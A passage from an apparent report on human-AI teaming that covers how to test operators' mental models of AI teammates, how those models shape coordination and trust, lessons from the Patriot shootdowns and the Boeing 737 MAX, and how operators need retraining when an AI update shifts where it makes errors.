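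People do not always know why they act as they do, and fluent speakers may seem to understand more than they do. The wording of a question matters too, since asking how trustworthy the AI is may make an operator more sceptical. Interviews work well for finding misunderstandings, which the tester can then turn into prediction questions for the whole crew.

### Inferring beliefs from who gets the task

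Testers can also infer what operators believe from the tasks they leave to the AI. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* with 45 people whose knowledge of French varied. Participants heard French sentences, read a machine's English translation of each, and either accepted the translation or sent it to be redone professionally. A separate program then used the finished text to answer a comprehension question, so that participants could not rely on general knowledge.

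Participants earned up to 12 points for a correct answer but lost a share of them for each sentence they redid, which was 3 points per sentence in a four-sentence passage. Participants who missed an error that made the program answer wrongly lost 6 points.

These point values show why a participant's choice does not directly show what they believe. Suppose a participant thinks that one sentence in a four-sentence passage has a probability *p* of containing a serious error. Accepting the sentence earns 12(1 − *p*) − 6*p* points on average, and redoing it earns 9, so redoing it is better when *p* exceeds one in six. A participant who redoes the sentence may therefore still be 80 percent sure that it is fine. On a real mission, fatigue, workload and orders from above also affect who gets a task, and the tester seldom knows how much each one matters.

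Participants' scores rose over 16 passages, and those with intermediate French improved fastest. People with basic French did not learn which sentences to send and tended to send more of them. The researchers also gave some participants extra help.

| Help | Questions the program answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Written transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
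| Likely errors highlighted | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Participants who saw highlighted errors often sent every highlighted sentence away, which produced the most correct answers but the lowest score. A tester who looked only at correct answers would have concluded that this group understood the machine best. Only 15 participants received each kind of help, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

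Another problem with the method is that participants read each translation before deciding, so they could reject a garbled sentence without knowing anything about when the machine fails. They learned most readily from clumsy or incomplete English and from unclear speech. They found it hardest to use the topic, although the machine did worse on sport than on science. Noticing a bad translation is a valuable skill, but to test whether operators can predict failures, testers should have them decide before they see the AI's output.

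### Why freezing the simulation measures something else

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed, appears to test understanding. The examiner stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The examiner then scores the answers against the actual state of the simulation, as *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

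*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, calls SAGAT the current gold standard but warns that adapting it can make it less valid. It recommends waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, spacing freezes three to six minutes apart at random, keeping each under two minutes, and asking 10 to 15 questions each time. Researchers often don't follow these recommendations. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight-simulator experiment, pilots answered four to eight questions at each of six fixed points. Bowers and colleagues stopped their four-minute rounds every minute and asked four questions each time, so their finding that all three groups were about equally aware is weak evidence.

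A perfect SAGAT score would not show that an operator has a good mental model, because most of the questions are about the present. The coordinator of a search aircraft may know that its battery is at 24 percent but not that it turns for home at 25, or may know the rule but not have checked the battery. Predicting what the aircraft will do next requires knowing both the battery level and the rule, so the examiner should ask for the current state and a prediction together.

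| Knows the battery level | Predicts the turn for home | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Teach the rule |
| No | No | Tell the operator the level and ask again; if the prediction is now right, practise watching the display |
| No | Yes | Ask for the reason, since the operator may have guessed |

### How many questions a quiz needs

The Georgia Tech experiment used a three-question quiz, with about 20 people in each group. The control group averaged 1.50 correct answers, and people who had read the document averaged 1.85. If these are the true averages, equal to 50 and 62 percent correct, an experiment of this size would detect the difference of 0.35 only about one time in four. The difference has a standard error of about 0.27 from chance variation, and it would have to reach about twice that, or 0.53, to count as significant.

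Longer quizzes help, but less than one might expect, because people in each group differ in how much they know regardless of training. The table shows the chance of detecting the same gap.

| 20 people per group | 3 questions | 12 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a group knows equally much | 25% | 74% |
| Individuals' true success rates vary by 15 points (standard deviation) | 22% | 45% |

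With no variation between individuals, researchers would need about 94 people per group to detect the gap four times out of five using three questions, or about 24 using 12 questions.

Short quizzes are even less reliable for judging one person. Someone who guesses on three two-choice questions will get all of them right one time in eight.

### A pass standard that puts the costliest mistakes first

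A supervisor can avoid being misled by averages or lucky guesses by testing in steps, starting with the situations in which a wrong expectation could lead to a death. An operator who fails the first step fails the test, regardless of the other results. The steps for the search aircraft's crew might look like this.

| Step | Test | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Costliest mistakes | Four scenarios each for a wood reported clear, circling, and a lost radio link: two that call for action and two that look similar but do not | All four right in each situation, with one retry on new scenarios |
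| Strengths and weaknesses | Estimate how many people in 10 the aircraft and a ground team would each find, in every documented condition | Right every time about which would find more, and no estimate for the aircraft more than 1 too high or 3 too low |
| Ordinary behaviour | Ten questions about its next action, with three possible answers each | Eight right |

Without the similar-looking scenarios, a crew that distrusted everything would pass. In one such scenario, the aircraft stays over one spot because someone forgot to release the Hold command. An operator who reacts the same way every time gets two out of four and fails.

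The first step requires perfect answers, which would be harsh without a retry. An operator who gets 95 percent of such scenarios right would pass all three situations only about 54 percent of the time with no retries, but about 90 percent of the time with one retry per situation. Someone who guesses at everything would still pass this step only about twice in a thousand attempts.

The limits on the estimates are stricter for overtrust because a crew that expects too much of the aircraft may leave a hiker in the woods, while one that expects too little wastes time. For an AI that has to act faster than any person can, such as one that intercepts missiles, a needless override may be the worse mistake, and the limits should be stricter for undertrust. These numbers are only a starting point. If crews pass the test and the aircraft still surprises them on missions, the supervisor should turn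 each surprise into a new scenario for the first step.

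## How mental models affect coordination and trust

An operator who passes a prediction test can say what the AI teammate will do next. During a mission, that ability shows in how the operator divides the work, when they share information, how often they check on the AI and when they step in.

### From prediction to teamwork

The table applies this to the coordinator of the imaginary aircraft that searches for missing hikers.

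| What the coordinator does | Prediction behind it | Result if the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the aircraft to open ground and the walkers to the woods | The aircraft finds more people than walkers do in the open and fewer under trees | Each searches where the other would do better |
| Orders it to a viewpoint the hiker's family has just mentioned | Left alone, it will go to the nearest unsearched square | It spends the last daylight on unlikely ground |
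| Checks its track more often near woods | It loses its position more often there | It marks squares as searched that it never flew over |
| Orders it home when it circles, but lets it turn back at 25 percent battery | Circling means it is lost, while the early return is normal | The coordinator interrupts correct behaviour or misses a fault |

Predicting a partner's behavior well can improve a team's results even if neither partner becomes more skilled. In the earlier vehicle example, knowing where the AI was weak raised the team's accuracy from 84.5 to 90.5 percent. In the Georgia Tech game, players who had been introduced to the AI aircraft gave it the dangerous work sooner.

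Timing the checks is harder. COHSE's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams*, a University of Michigan project, points out that people who overtrust a machine leave it alone too long, while people who undertrust it spend time on supervision that their other tasks need. A simple calculation shows what the operator has to know. Suppose a check takes *c* minutes of attention, the AI fails λ times a minute, and each minute of an unnoticed failure does as much harm as losing *k* minutes of attention. If the operator checks every *T* minutes, a failure lasts about *T*/2 minutes before anyone sees it. The cost per minute is then roughly

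*c*/*T* + λ*kT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*k*).

Suppose a check takes six seconds and *k* is 5. If the aircraft loses its position once every 100 minutes over open ground, the coordinator should check it every two minutes. If it loses its position once every four minutes at the edge of a wood, the coordinator should check it every 24 seconds. Using either interval in both places would more than double the combined burden of checking and undetected errors in one of them. A coordinator who only has a general sense that the aircraft is fairly reliable therefore can't work out when to check it.

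### Evidence from human teams

Mathieu and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a PC combat simulation and used similarity ratings to measure how well partners' mental models matched. Pairs with similar models of the task or of teamwork cooperated and performed better. The quality of their cooperation fully accounted for the link between similar models and performance, so similar models seem to have improved performance by helping partners cooperate.

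In 2010 Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of what team members know and how they perform. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated the analysis to 128 studies and 4,943 teams. The studies cover shared mental models and also team knowledge in which members know different things and know who knows what.

| Team knowledge | Correlation with how the team works | Correlation with performance |
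|---|---|---|
| Both kinds together | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Members' models are similar or accurate | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Members know who knows what | 0.44 | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.35 means that a team in the top half for knowledge has about a 61 percent chance of being in the top half for performance. The link varies widely between settings, with most correlations between 0.16 and 0.55. The average is also less precise than it looks, because some of the 4,943 teams must appear more than once in the performance analysis, which includes 7,775.

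In the 2010 analysis, knowing who knows what had the stronger link with performance, but the update reversed that order. The ranking evidently depends on which studies are included. The earlier analysis also differs from Mathieu and colleagues on one point. Team knowledge explained a further 7 percent of the variation in performance after allowing for cohesion and for how the team worked, so it seems to help in ways that researchers' measures of teamwork miss. That is plausible because good coordination often leaves nothing to record, as when a pilot rightly expects a wingman to cover the left side and so says and does nothing about it.

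These correlations come from teams of people, and the National Academies committee considered it unclear whether models of human teaming suit teams with an AI. When an AI's behaviour is fixed and the operator has to adjust, the similarity of mental models matters less than their accuracy, and the figure of 0.39 combines the two. The finding about knowing who knows what may carry over more easily. A coordinator who knows that the aircraft has a heat camera but no information from the family can use that knowledge even if the aircraft has no information about the coordinator.

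### Teams with an AI member

Some AI teammates cannot anticipate what others need. The committee describes a computer program that acted as pilot in a three-member drone crew. It could exchange messages in restricted English, but its two human teammates had to ask for the information they needed, which delayed their work on each target. In time the humans picked up the program's habits, and coordination broke down across the team. Even so, *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reports that teams with the program performed as well as all-human teams in the same simulation. A team that coordinates badly can match others' scores by making up for it elsewhere.

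Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022) studied shared mental models in *Let's Think Together!* Teams of three, some with one or two AI members, allocated scarce resources in NeoCITIES, a simulation of a city's emergency services. Teams with and without AI members developed a shared understanding gradually, and communication sped this up. Teams with AI members benefited particularly from messages about actions and from stating their goals explicitly. They also trusted the AI less, felt that the team shared less understanding, and varied in how similar their mental models were. An operator working with an AI may therefore have to state things that a human partner would pick up unprompted.

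Lower trust does not always mean worse results. *I See You*, another NeoCITIES study, found that teams with AI members outperformed all-human teams, and that teams with more than one AI did best. Schadd (2022) tested teams whose members could hand tasks to one another. People developed more accurate mental models of the AI agents when the agents explained their requests and replies, but the teams performed no better. In a pilot study with software agents only, handing over tasks did improve performance when each agent had accurate information about the others' skills. The results may differ because software always acts on its information about its partners, and people may not.

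### When people only believe that a teammate is an AI

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three fly a spacecraft back to Earth in virtual reality, steering through rings on the way. One member controlled the thrust, one the pitch and one the yaw (the turn to left or right), and each saw only part of the view. Ten teams consisted of three newcomers to the task. In twelve others, the researchers told two newcomers that the third member, Alice, was an advanced AI that could understand and talk to them, when she was actually a human experimenter who was expert at the task.

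The teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings overall.

| Trials | Were the all-human teams better? |
|---|---|
| Easy rings | No significant difference (*p* = 0.44) |
| Intermediate rings | Yes (*p* = 0.027) |
| Hard rings | Yes (*p* = 0.049) |
| First session | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |
| Second session | Yes (*p* = 0.003) |
| Third session | Yes (*p* = 0.001) |
| No talking allowed | Yes (*p* = 0.002) |
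| Free conversation | Yes (*p* = 0.001) |

Participants who flew with Alice moved their controls more than people in all-human teams did, although Alice moved hers about as often as a human newcomer. The participants also spoke less often and more briefly. Qin and colleagues suspect that they were compensating for faults they saw in the supposed AI. Reduced conversation cannot fully explain the extra control movement, because the gap was just as clear when nobody was allowed to talk.

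Participants may have made the extra control movements because they had trouble predicting what Alice would do. A person who can't tell what a partner will do next corrects constantly, and those corrections make the craft harder for everyone else to predict. But the researchers did not ask participants what they expected Alice to do, so this explanation remains a guess.

The study design also allows other explanations for the gap. The all-human teams took part in a first phase and the teams with Alice in a second. The expert had trained to fly consistently, while three newcomers were free to adapt to each other. Qin and colleagues suggest that the AI's limited ability to adapt contributed to the gap, but since Alice was a human expert, this makes sense only if the consistent flying was to blame. A third group, with the same expert introduced as a person, would show how much of the gap came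 from the label.

The studies do not support a general verdict on AI teammates. Schmutz and colleagues report that adding one often reduces coordination, communication and trust, but the NeoCITIES result shows that a team can still perform better with one. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. Members of an emergency-services team can each make decisions for a while before they affect one another, whereas three people steering one craft affect each other every second. Poor predictions of a teammate's actions do more harm when team members affect each other constantly.

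### Watching an automated pilot

The Georgia Tech study of surveillance crews shows how hard it is to time an intervention. Agbeyibor and colleagues compared two versions of the automated pilot. The simpler one flew a fixed search pattern, and the human analyst had to steer it around enemy ships' weapons. The more advanced one avoided the weapons itself, at each moment changing its intended course only as much as needed to stay out of range of every ship. If the analyst's orders went through the same calculation, an order to fly close to a ship would have produced a detour, which an analyst who didn't know the rule could take for disobedience.

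The advanced pilot made missions slower, but it reduced damage when there were many ships, and results varied less between crews. Its effect on situation awareness is less clear. With many ships, 70.3 percent of participants correctly answered a question about the situation after flying with the simple pilot, compared with 44.4 percent after the advanced one. But one question asked how many red targets had appeared and accepted answers that were off by one, while the other asked which quarter of the area had held the fewest ships. The second question may have been harder.

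Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control station as much with the advanced pilot as with the simple one, so looking away would not explain any drop in awareness. They may instead have stopped considering whether the aircraft was about to fly into range, because the pilot normally prevented it. But the advanced pilot occasionally flew into range without a warning when its calculation failed, and an analyst who had learned only that it avoids ships would have had no reason to intervene.

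A designer can also help operators with the timing directly. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) studied pilots during live air-combat manoeuvres in which simulated autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft while the pilots worked on other combat tasks. With a system for calibrating their attention, the pilots performed better, reported a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more than they did without it. The increase in trust is beneficial only if the agents were reliable enough to justify it. Pilots could also come to rely on such a system for part of what a mental model would otherwise provide, and might cope badly when it fails, so their training should include some flights without it.

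### How trust follows from a mental model

A mental model that lets an operator predict when an AI teammate will fail gives the operator a reason to trust it more in some situations than in others. Most of Agbeyibor and colleagues' participants said they would rely on the automated pilot for general navigation in real life but would hesitate to let it fly close to enemy ships. Those who had experienced a failure said their trust had fallen, so some of them learned this limit by taking damage.

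Trust can also change without any gain in understanding. Participants in Qin and colleagues' study rated Alice's leadership, helpfulness and trustworthiness more highly as the sessions went on, but they did not discover that she was a person, and their teams continued to do worse than the all-human ones. Knowledge can also push trust too high, as it apparently did for the people who learned how a writing assistant worked and then accepted more of its mistakes.

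In other cases, better understanding seems to lower trust. McNeese and colleagues followed 22 teams through ten missions in a drone simulation, in two sessions one or two weeks apart. As in Johnson and colleagues' experiment, a hidden experimenter with a restricted vocabulary played the supposedly synthetic pilot. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale between the sessions. In the meantime, every team had faced several staged failures. The last, the hijacking that Johnson and colleagues also staged, came at the end of the tenth mission, shortly before the final questionnaire. Only 41 percent of teams dealt with it successfully, so participants who trusted the pilot less afterwards were probably right to do so.

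From the first session to the second, the most successful teams agreed less that chatting with the pilot felt like talking to a real person (2.76, then 2.34) and that they enjoyed working with it (3.19, then 2.55). Their opinion was wrong, since the pilot was a real person, but thinking of it as a machine was a better guide to its behaviour because it followed a script and could not chat.

McNeese and colleagues also conclude that low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than medium- and high-performing ones, but their data support this only weakly. Averaged over all 25 questions, trust did not differ significantly between the three groups (*p* = 0.72). Only one question about the pilot separated them, which asked whether participants would tell it about their own mistakes, and there only the gap between low and medium teams was significant. The study also cannot show whether low trust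 harms performance or poor performance lowers trust. The researchers state in one passage that low trust causes problems, but later leave the question open.

For a supervisor, then, neither a rise nor a fall in trust is a goal in itself. According to the summary of *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), the US Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents. Comfort is a poor target, since Johnson and colleagues' calibration training kept reported trust steady without helping teams overcome more failures. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies, offers a better one. It concludes that human-AI teaming works best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust how much they delegate in each phase of a task. The review did not grade the quality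 of the studies, so its conclusion is more a reasonable summary of the field than a measured effect.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operated Patriot, an air-defence system whose computer tracks flying objects, classifies them and can fire by itself. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

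The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired because their mental model of the system did not include this kind of error. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had covered general types of threat more than false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

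In the second case, the computer reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. The error concerned what a command would do in a particular mode, which operators can learn from a page of documentation and an hour of practice.

A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, making nearly a third of its alarms wrong. A crew with that figure in mind has a reason to use some of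 its minute to look for other evidence. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, wrote that prewar tests had revealed the misclassification, but that crews' training took little account of it.

Patriot differs from most AI teammates of 2026. Unlike the developers of many learned systems, its engineers wrote the rules it used to classify objects, so they could have listed the aircraft movements that looked like a missile and taught them to crews. Patriot also had one narrow job, and its crew supervised it without sharing a task with it. But a more capable AI can still leave its operators in the same position as Patriot's crew, with one recommendation, little time and hardly any independent means of checking it.

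### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers think the word "teammate" encourages false predictions. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them from their teams. They recommended looking for other ways to organise groups of people and robots. Ben Shneiderman objects that the word leads people to expect more than designers can deliver. Both concerns apply to the automated pilot that flew into weapon range without reporting that it had no safe route left. An analyst who thinks of the program as a fellow crew member could easily expect it to report this, as a human pilot would have.

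The National Academies committee, which defines a team by interdependent work, accepts part of the criticism, since it considers humanlike features in an AI misleading. Its comparison with working animals also bears on Groom and Nass's argument. Dogs are thought to learn how their handlers behave in a given situation without forming ideas about their minds, and they still make good partners. The committee admits that researchers do not yet know the limits of teaming with an AI that has only this kind of understanding.

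Its practical argument is stronger. More than three decades of research on teamwork draw attention to faults that tool designers tend to overlook. If the drone program had been judged purely as a tool, its failure to provide information unprompted might not have counted as a defect, because no one expects a tool to predict what its user will need next. ARLIS (2022), a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security, likewise argues that an AI meant for a team must be designed from the start to meet the requirements of teamwork, and warns that people are less likely to adopt technology that ignores human needs.

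Those who favor the word "teammate" are largely thinking of designers, who gain from thinking about teams, while its critics are concerned with what operators will assume. Dropping the word would not settle that concern, because "AI" brings assumptions of its own, and participants in Qin and colleagues' study had trouble with a partner that the researchers had introduced as an AI. Operators need to be told which parts of a teammate's job the system does. For example, telling a search crew that the system will not alert them when it has lost its position protects them better than calling it a "teammate" or a "tool".

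## Retraining operators when the AI changes

Even a minor update can change which cases an AI teammate gets wrong, so an operator who understood the old version may be wrong about the new one. Operators who don't know about the change will keep relying on the AI wherever the old version was good.

### Why a better AI can make a worse team

In software engineering, a new version is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, applied the term to AI updates, asking whether the mental model a person formed of the old version still works with the new one. A shorter paper on the same work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year the doctor has learned to trust it on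 elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor has no reason to check its predictions for them more closely.

A worked example shows how much this can cost. Suppose an AI identifies vehicles in 100 aerial pictures.

| Where | Pictures | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 70 | 70 | 60 |
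| Towns | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 90 |

The operator is right 90 percent of the time on pictures they examine themselves, and has learned to accept the AI's answers on pictures of open ground and check its answers on every picture of a town. The new version of the AI makes ten errors, all on the 15 pictures of open ground taken in low sun.

| Who decides | Calculation | Right out of 100 |
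|---|---|---|
| Old version, operator checks towns | 70 + 27 | 97 |
| New version, operator still checks towns | 60 + 27 | 87 |
| New version alone | 60 + 30 | 90 |
| New version, operator checks low-sun pictures instead | 55 + 13.5 + 30 | 98.5 |

After the AI improved by ten points, the team's performance fell by ten points. The operator, whose mental model of the AI was outdated, did worse than the AI would have done alone. Once the operator learned where the AI now made errors, the team beat its old result and examined half as many pictures.

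### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure an update by its compatibility score:

cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right.

Here both versions are right on 60 open-ground pictures and 10 town pictures, so the score is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5 percent. This is the lowest possible score for an update from 80 to 90 percent accuracy, because the new version makes only ten errors and so can get wrong at most ten of the 80 pictures the old version got right.

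The score can be the same for an update that harms the team and one that doesn't. If the ten new errors had fallen on the ten town pictures that the old version got right, accuracy would still be 90 percent and the score still 87.5 percent, but the team would stay at 97 percent because the operator checks towns anyway. To account for this, Bansal and colleagues also call an update "locally compatible" if it introduces no errors in cases where the user trusts the AI. A developer who knows which cases operators accept unchecked should calculate the score on those alone. In the example, it is 86 percent for the harmful update and 100 percent for the harmless one.

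### An experiment with updates

To test the effect on people, the researchers returned to the imaginary assembly line and its AI, Marvin. Each worker judged 150 objects. After the 75th, some workers got an updated Marvin whose accuracy had risen from 80 to 85 percent.

| Update | Effect on Marvin's errors | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Fails on fewer objects, for example only small blue squares instead of all blue squares | Higher than with no update |
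| Incompatible | Fails on some objects it used to get right | Lower than with no update |

A third group, whose Marvin became more accurate within the same error boundary, served as a further comparison.

The incompatible update did so much damage because workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin failed would average 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting a single new error on trust lost more than that whole gain. In high-risk work, where a mistake does far more harm than a correct decision does good, a small gain in accuracy rarely makes up for a period of relearning.

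The researchers also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Prediction | Score, logistic regression (a simple model) | Score, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | 72% | 53% |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 66% | 63% |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | 40% | 76% |

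These scores are low, but the 40 percent may overstate the problem. The researchers judged improvement by how well a model ranked people by risk, not by how often its yes-or-no answers were right. If the old model was right more than 62.5 percent of the time, a score of 40 percent means the new model gave fewer right answers overall. Part of the change may therefore come from how each model turned a risk into a yes or no.

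Developers can make updates more compatible by changing what they train the model to minimise. Ordinary training minimises a penalty for errors, *L*. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty:

*L* + λ*D*,

where *D* is the same penalty counted only on cases the old version got right. With λ = 2, an error on one of those cases costs three times as much as an error elsewhere. Raising λ at first made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but beyond a certain point each gain in compatibility cost a good deal. The researchers did not have people work with the models trained this way, so the benefit to a team remains an inference from the assembly line.

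They consider retraining users a complementary remedy with its own drawbacks. Updates may come too often or change too much, and developers may be unable to summarise the changes in words.

### How aviation grades a change

Airlines face a similar problem when a manufacturer changes an aircraft that pilots already fly. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) board decides how much extra training, called differences training, the change requires. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes five levels of training and a matching scale for the check that follows.

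| Level | Training | When it is enough | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Self-study, such as a revised manual page | The difference is minor or obvious | None at the time |
| B | Lectures, videos or computer lessons | Pilots need help to understand a system or procedure | On the task or system |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the system | Pilots need skill with one system or task | On such a device |
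| D | Practice on a device that flies manoeuvres in real time | Pilots must combine several skills | On all the differences, in realistic scenarios |
| E | A full flight simulator | The whole task differs significantly | A full proficiency check |

One of the tests for Level A suits AI teammates well. Under that test, self-study is enough for a change if the pilot could skip or forget the information without harming safety. The FAA's example is a new engine mount that makes the aircraft vibrate more in descent.

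The board can check the manufacturer's proposed training level by having pilots take the training and then testing them. It also sets a level for each direction, because a pilot moving from the new model to the old one may need different training from one moving the other way. For emergency procedures that routine checks might never cover, it can require practice at set intervals.

The method depends on a list of differences between the old and new versions. Aircraft engineers can write this list because they designed the changes. The developers of a learned system may know only that they trained it on more data, in which case they have to find the differences by running both versions on the same cases.

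### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the most thoroughly investigated failure of differences training, the system at fault was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, not an AI teammate. The case is still relevant because a machine that pilots thought they knew had begun to act in a new way.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

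The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. Boeing wanted to keep training for pilots moving from the previous model at Level B, which requires no simulator. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly both models interchangeably. Airlines' documents originally mentioned MCAS, but the references were removed at Boeing's request, and most pilots did not know the system existed. The FAA estimated that pilots could complete the approved computer course in about two hours.

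Boeing assumed that airline pilots would react quickly if MCAS activated wrongly, although it had evidence that they might struggle. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic".

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX caused its MCAS software to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the motor MCAS was using, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but did not mention that cutting the power had solved the problem. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

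Boeing and the FAA sent pilots written warnings in early November 2018. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of sensor fault set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and 157 people died.

Even then, regulators did not immediately require simulator practice. An FAA draft covered by AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements* added MCAS to ground training only. Boeing reversed its position in January 2020 and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. By October, the FAA was proposing five simulator scenarios and a demonstration of MCAS, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Releases Proposed 737 MAX Training Requirements* (2020). The final order in the Federal Register (2020) confirmed the need for a full flight simulator. The FAA also added simulator training for pilots of the previous model, which had similar trim and warning systems.

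Better training alone would not have made the aircraft safe. A system that could repeatedly force the nose down because of one faulty sensor was a bad design, and Boeing changed the software as well as the training. But the flight on 28 October shows how much the right knowledge helped. The off-duty pilot probably knew nothing of MCAS, but recognising a sign and knowing what to do about it was enough. The next crew lacked that knowledge because it was missing from the log.

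The committee's findings about money suggest that, for AI teammates too, the decision about how much training an update requires should not belong to whoever pays for the training or sells the product on the promise that it needs little training.

### Teammates that adapt to their operator

Some AI teammates change without an update because they adapt to the person they work with. This could spare operators some relearning, but it also means that a correct mental model of the AI can go out of date within a week, with no new version number to mark the change.

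Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, studied how to train AI agents in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. Two players must agree on one of three recipes without talking, and each supplies half the ingredients. Pairs trained together succeeded every time, but the same agents succeeded only 18.75 percent of the time with unfamiliar partners, because they had developed private signals that nobody else understood. An AI and an operator who adapt only to each other could likewise work well together but struggle when someone else takes the shift.

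The researchers address this by training agents in layers. The first agents are simple and always make the same recipe. A second set learns to adapt to those agents and is then frozen. The final agent trains with the frozen adaptive agents, which respond to it but cannot develop private conventions with it. Six agent designs succeeded with unfamiliar adaptive partners in 35 to 63 percent of episodes after training with fixed partners only, and in 68 to 92 percent after layered training.

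In a test, 25 people each played ten episodes with each agent. Pairs with the layered-training agent completed 79.6 percent of their dishes, compared with 52 percent for pairs with the strongest rival (*p* = 0.024). Results with the layered-training agent improved from episode to episode, while results with the rival stayed flat.

The agent succeeded by learning to lead. With simulated partners, it usually chose a recipe first, and when it did, the partner followed in 84 percent of cases. Operators who believe that an AI teammate is adapting to them may be adapting to it, which is harmless when the AI is choosing a recipe but not when it is choosing where to search. The study measured success in a game, not whether participants understood their partner.

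Until there is better evidence, a high-risk team can let the AI adapt between missions but not during them, record what it has changed, and keep a way to restore its standard behaviour. Swapping crews for one practice session will show whether the AI and its regular operator have developed habits that nobody else can follow.

### Agents replaced every few months

Suppliers of language-model agents often replace the underlying model every few months, sometimes before users have learned the last one. In the vehicle example, the team makes ten more mistakes per 100 pictures with the new version until the operator notices the change, and 1.5 fewer per 100 afterwards. An operator who takes 300 pictures to notice makes 30 extra mistakes, and needs another 2,000 pictures to make up for them. If the next update arrives before then, the team will have made more mistakes than if it had kept the old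 version, though it will have done less checking. An organisation can avoid this by skipping some releases, or by keeping the old version in service until operators have trained on the new one.

The compatibility score is also harder to interpret for agents, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, a second run will repeat only about 90 percent of the first run's successes. An unchanged agent would therefore score about 90 percent against itself, and a new version that scored 88 might be just as compatible. Testers should first run the old version twice to find this baseline, then run each task several times and compare the two versions' success rates by type of task.

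### A procedure for each new version

The software on the imaginary aircraft that searches for missing hikers is about to change from version 4.2 to 4.3. The organisation starts a record, and the supplier helps to fill it in.

| Entry | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|
| What changed | Detection software and the response to a lost radio link; same camera and commands |
| Results on the same test flights | Woodland: finds 7 people in 10, up from 3. Open ground: 8 in 10, as before |
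| New errors | Misses people lying in long grass, whom 4.2 found |
| Fixed errors | No longer mistakes warm rocks for people |
| Not tested | Snow, smoke, or a valley with another aircraft in it |
| Trained crews | Names and dates |

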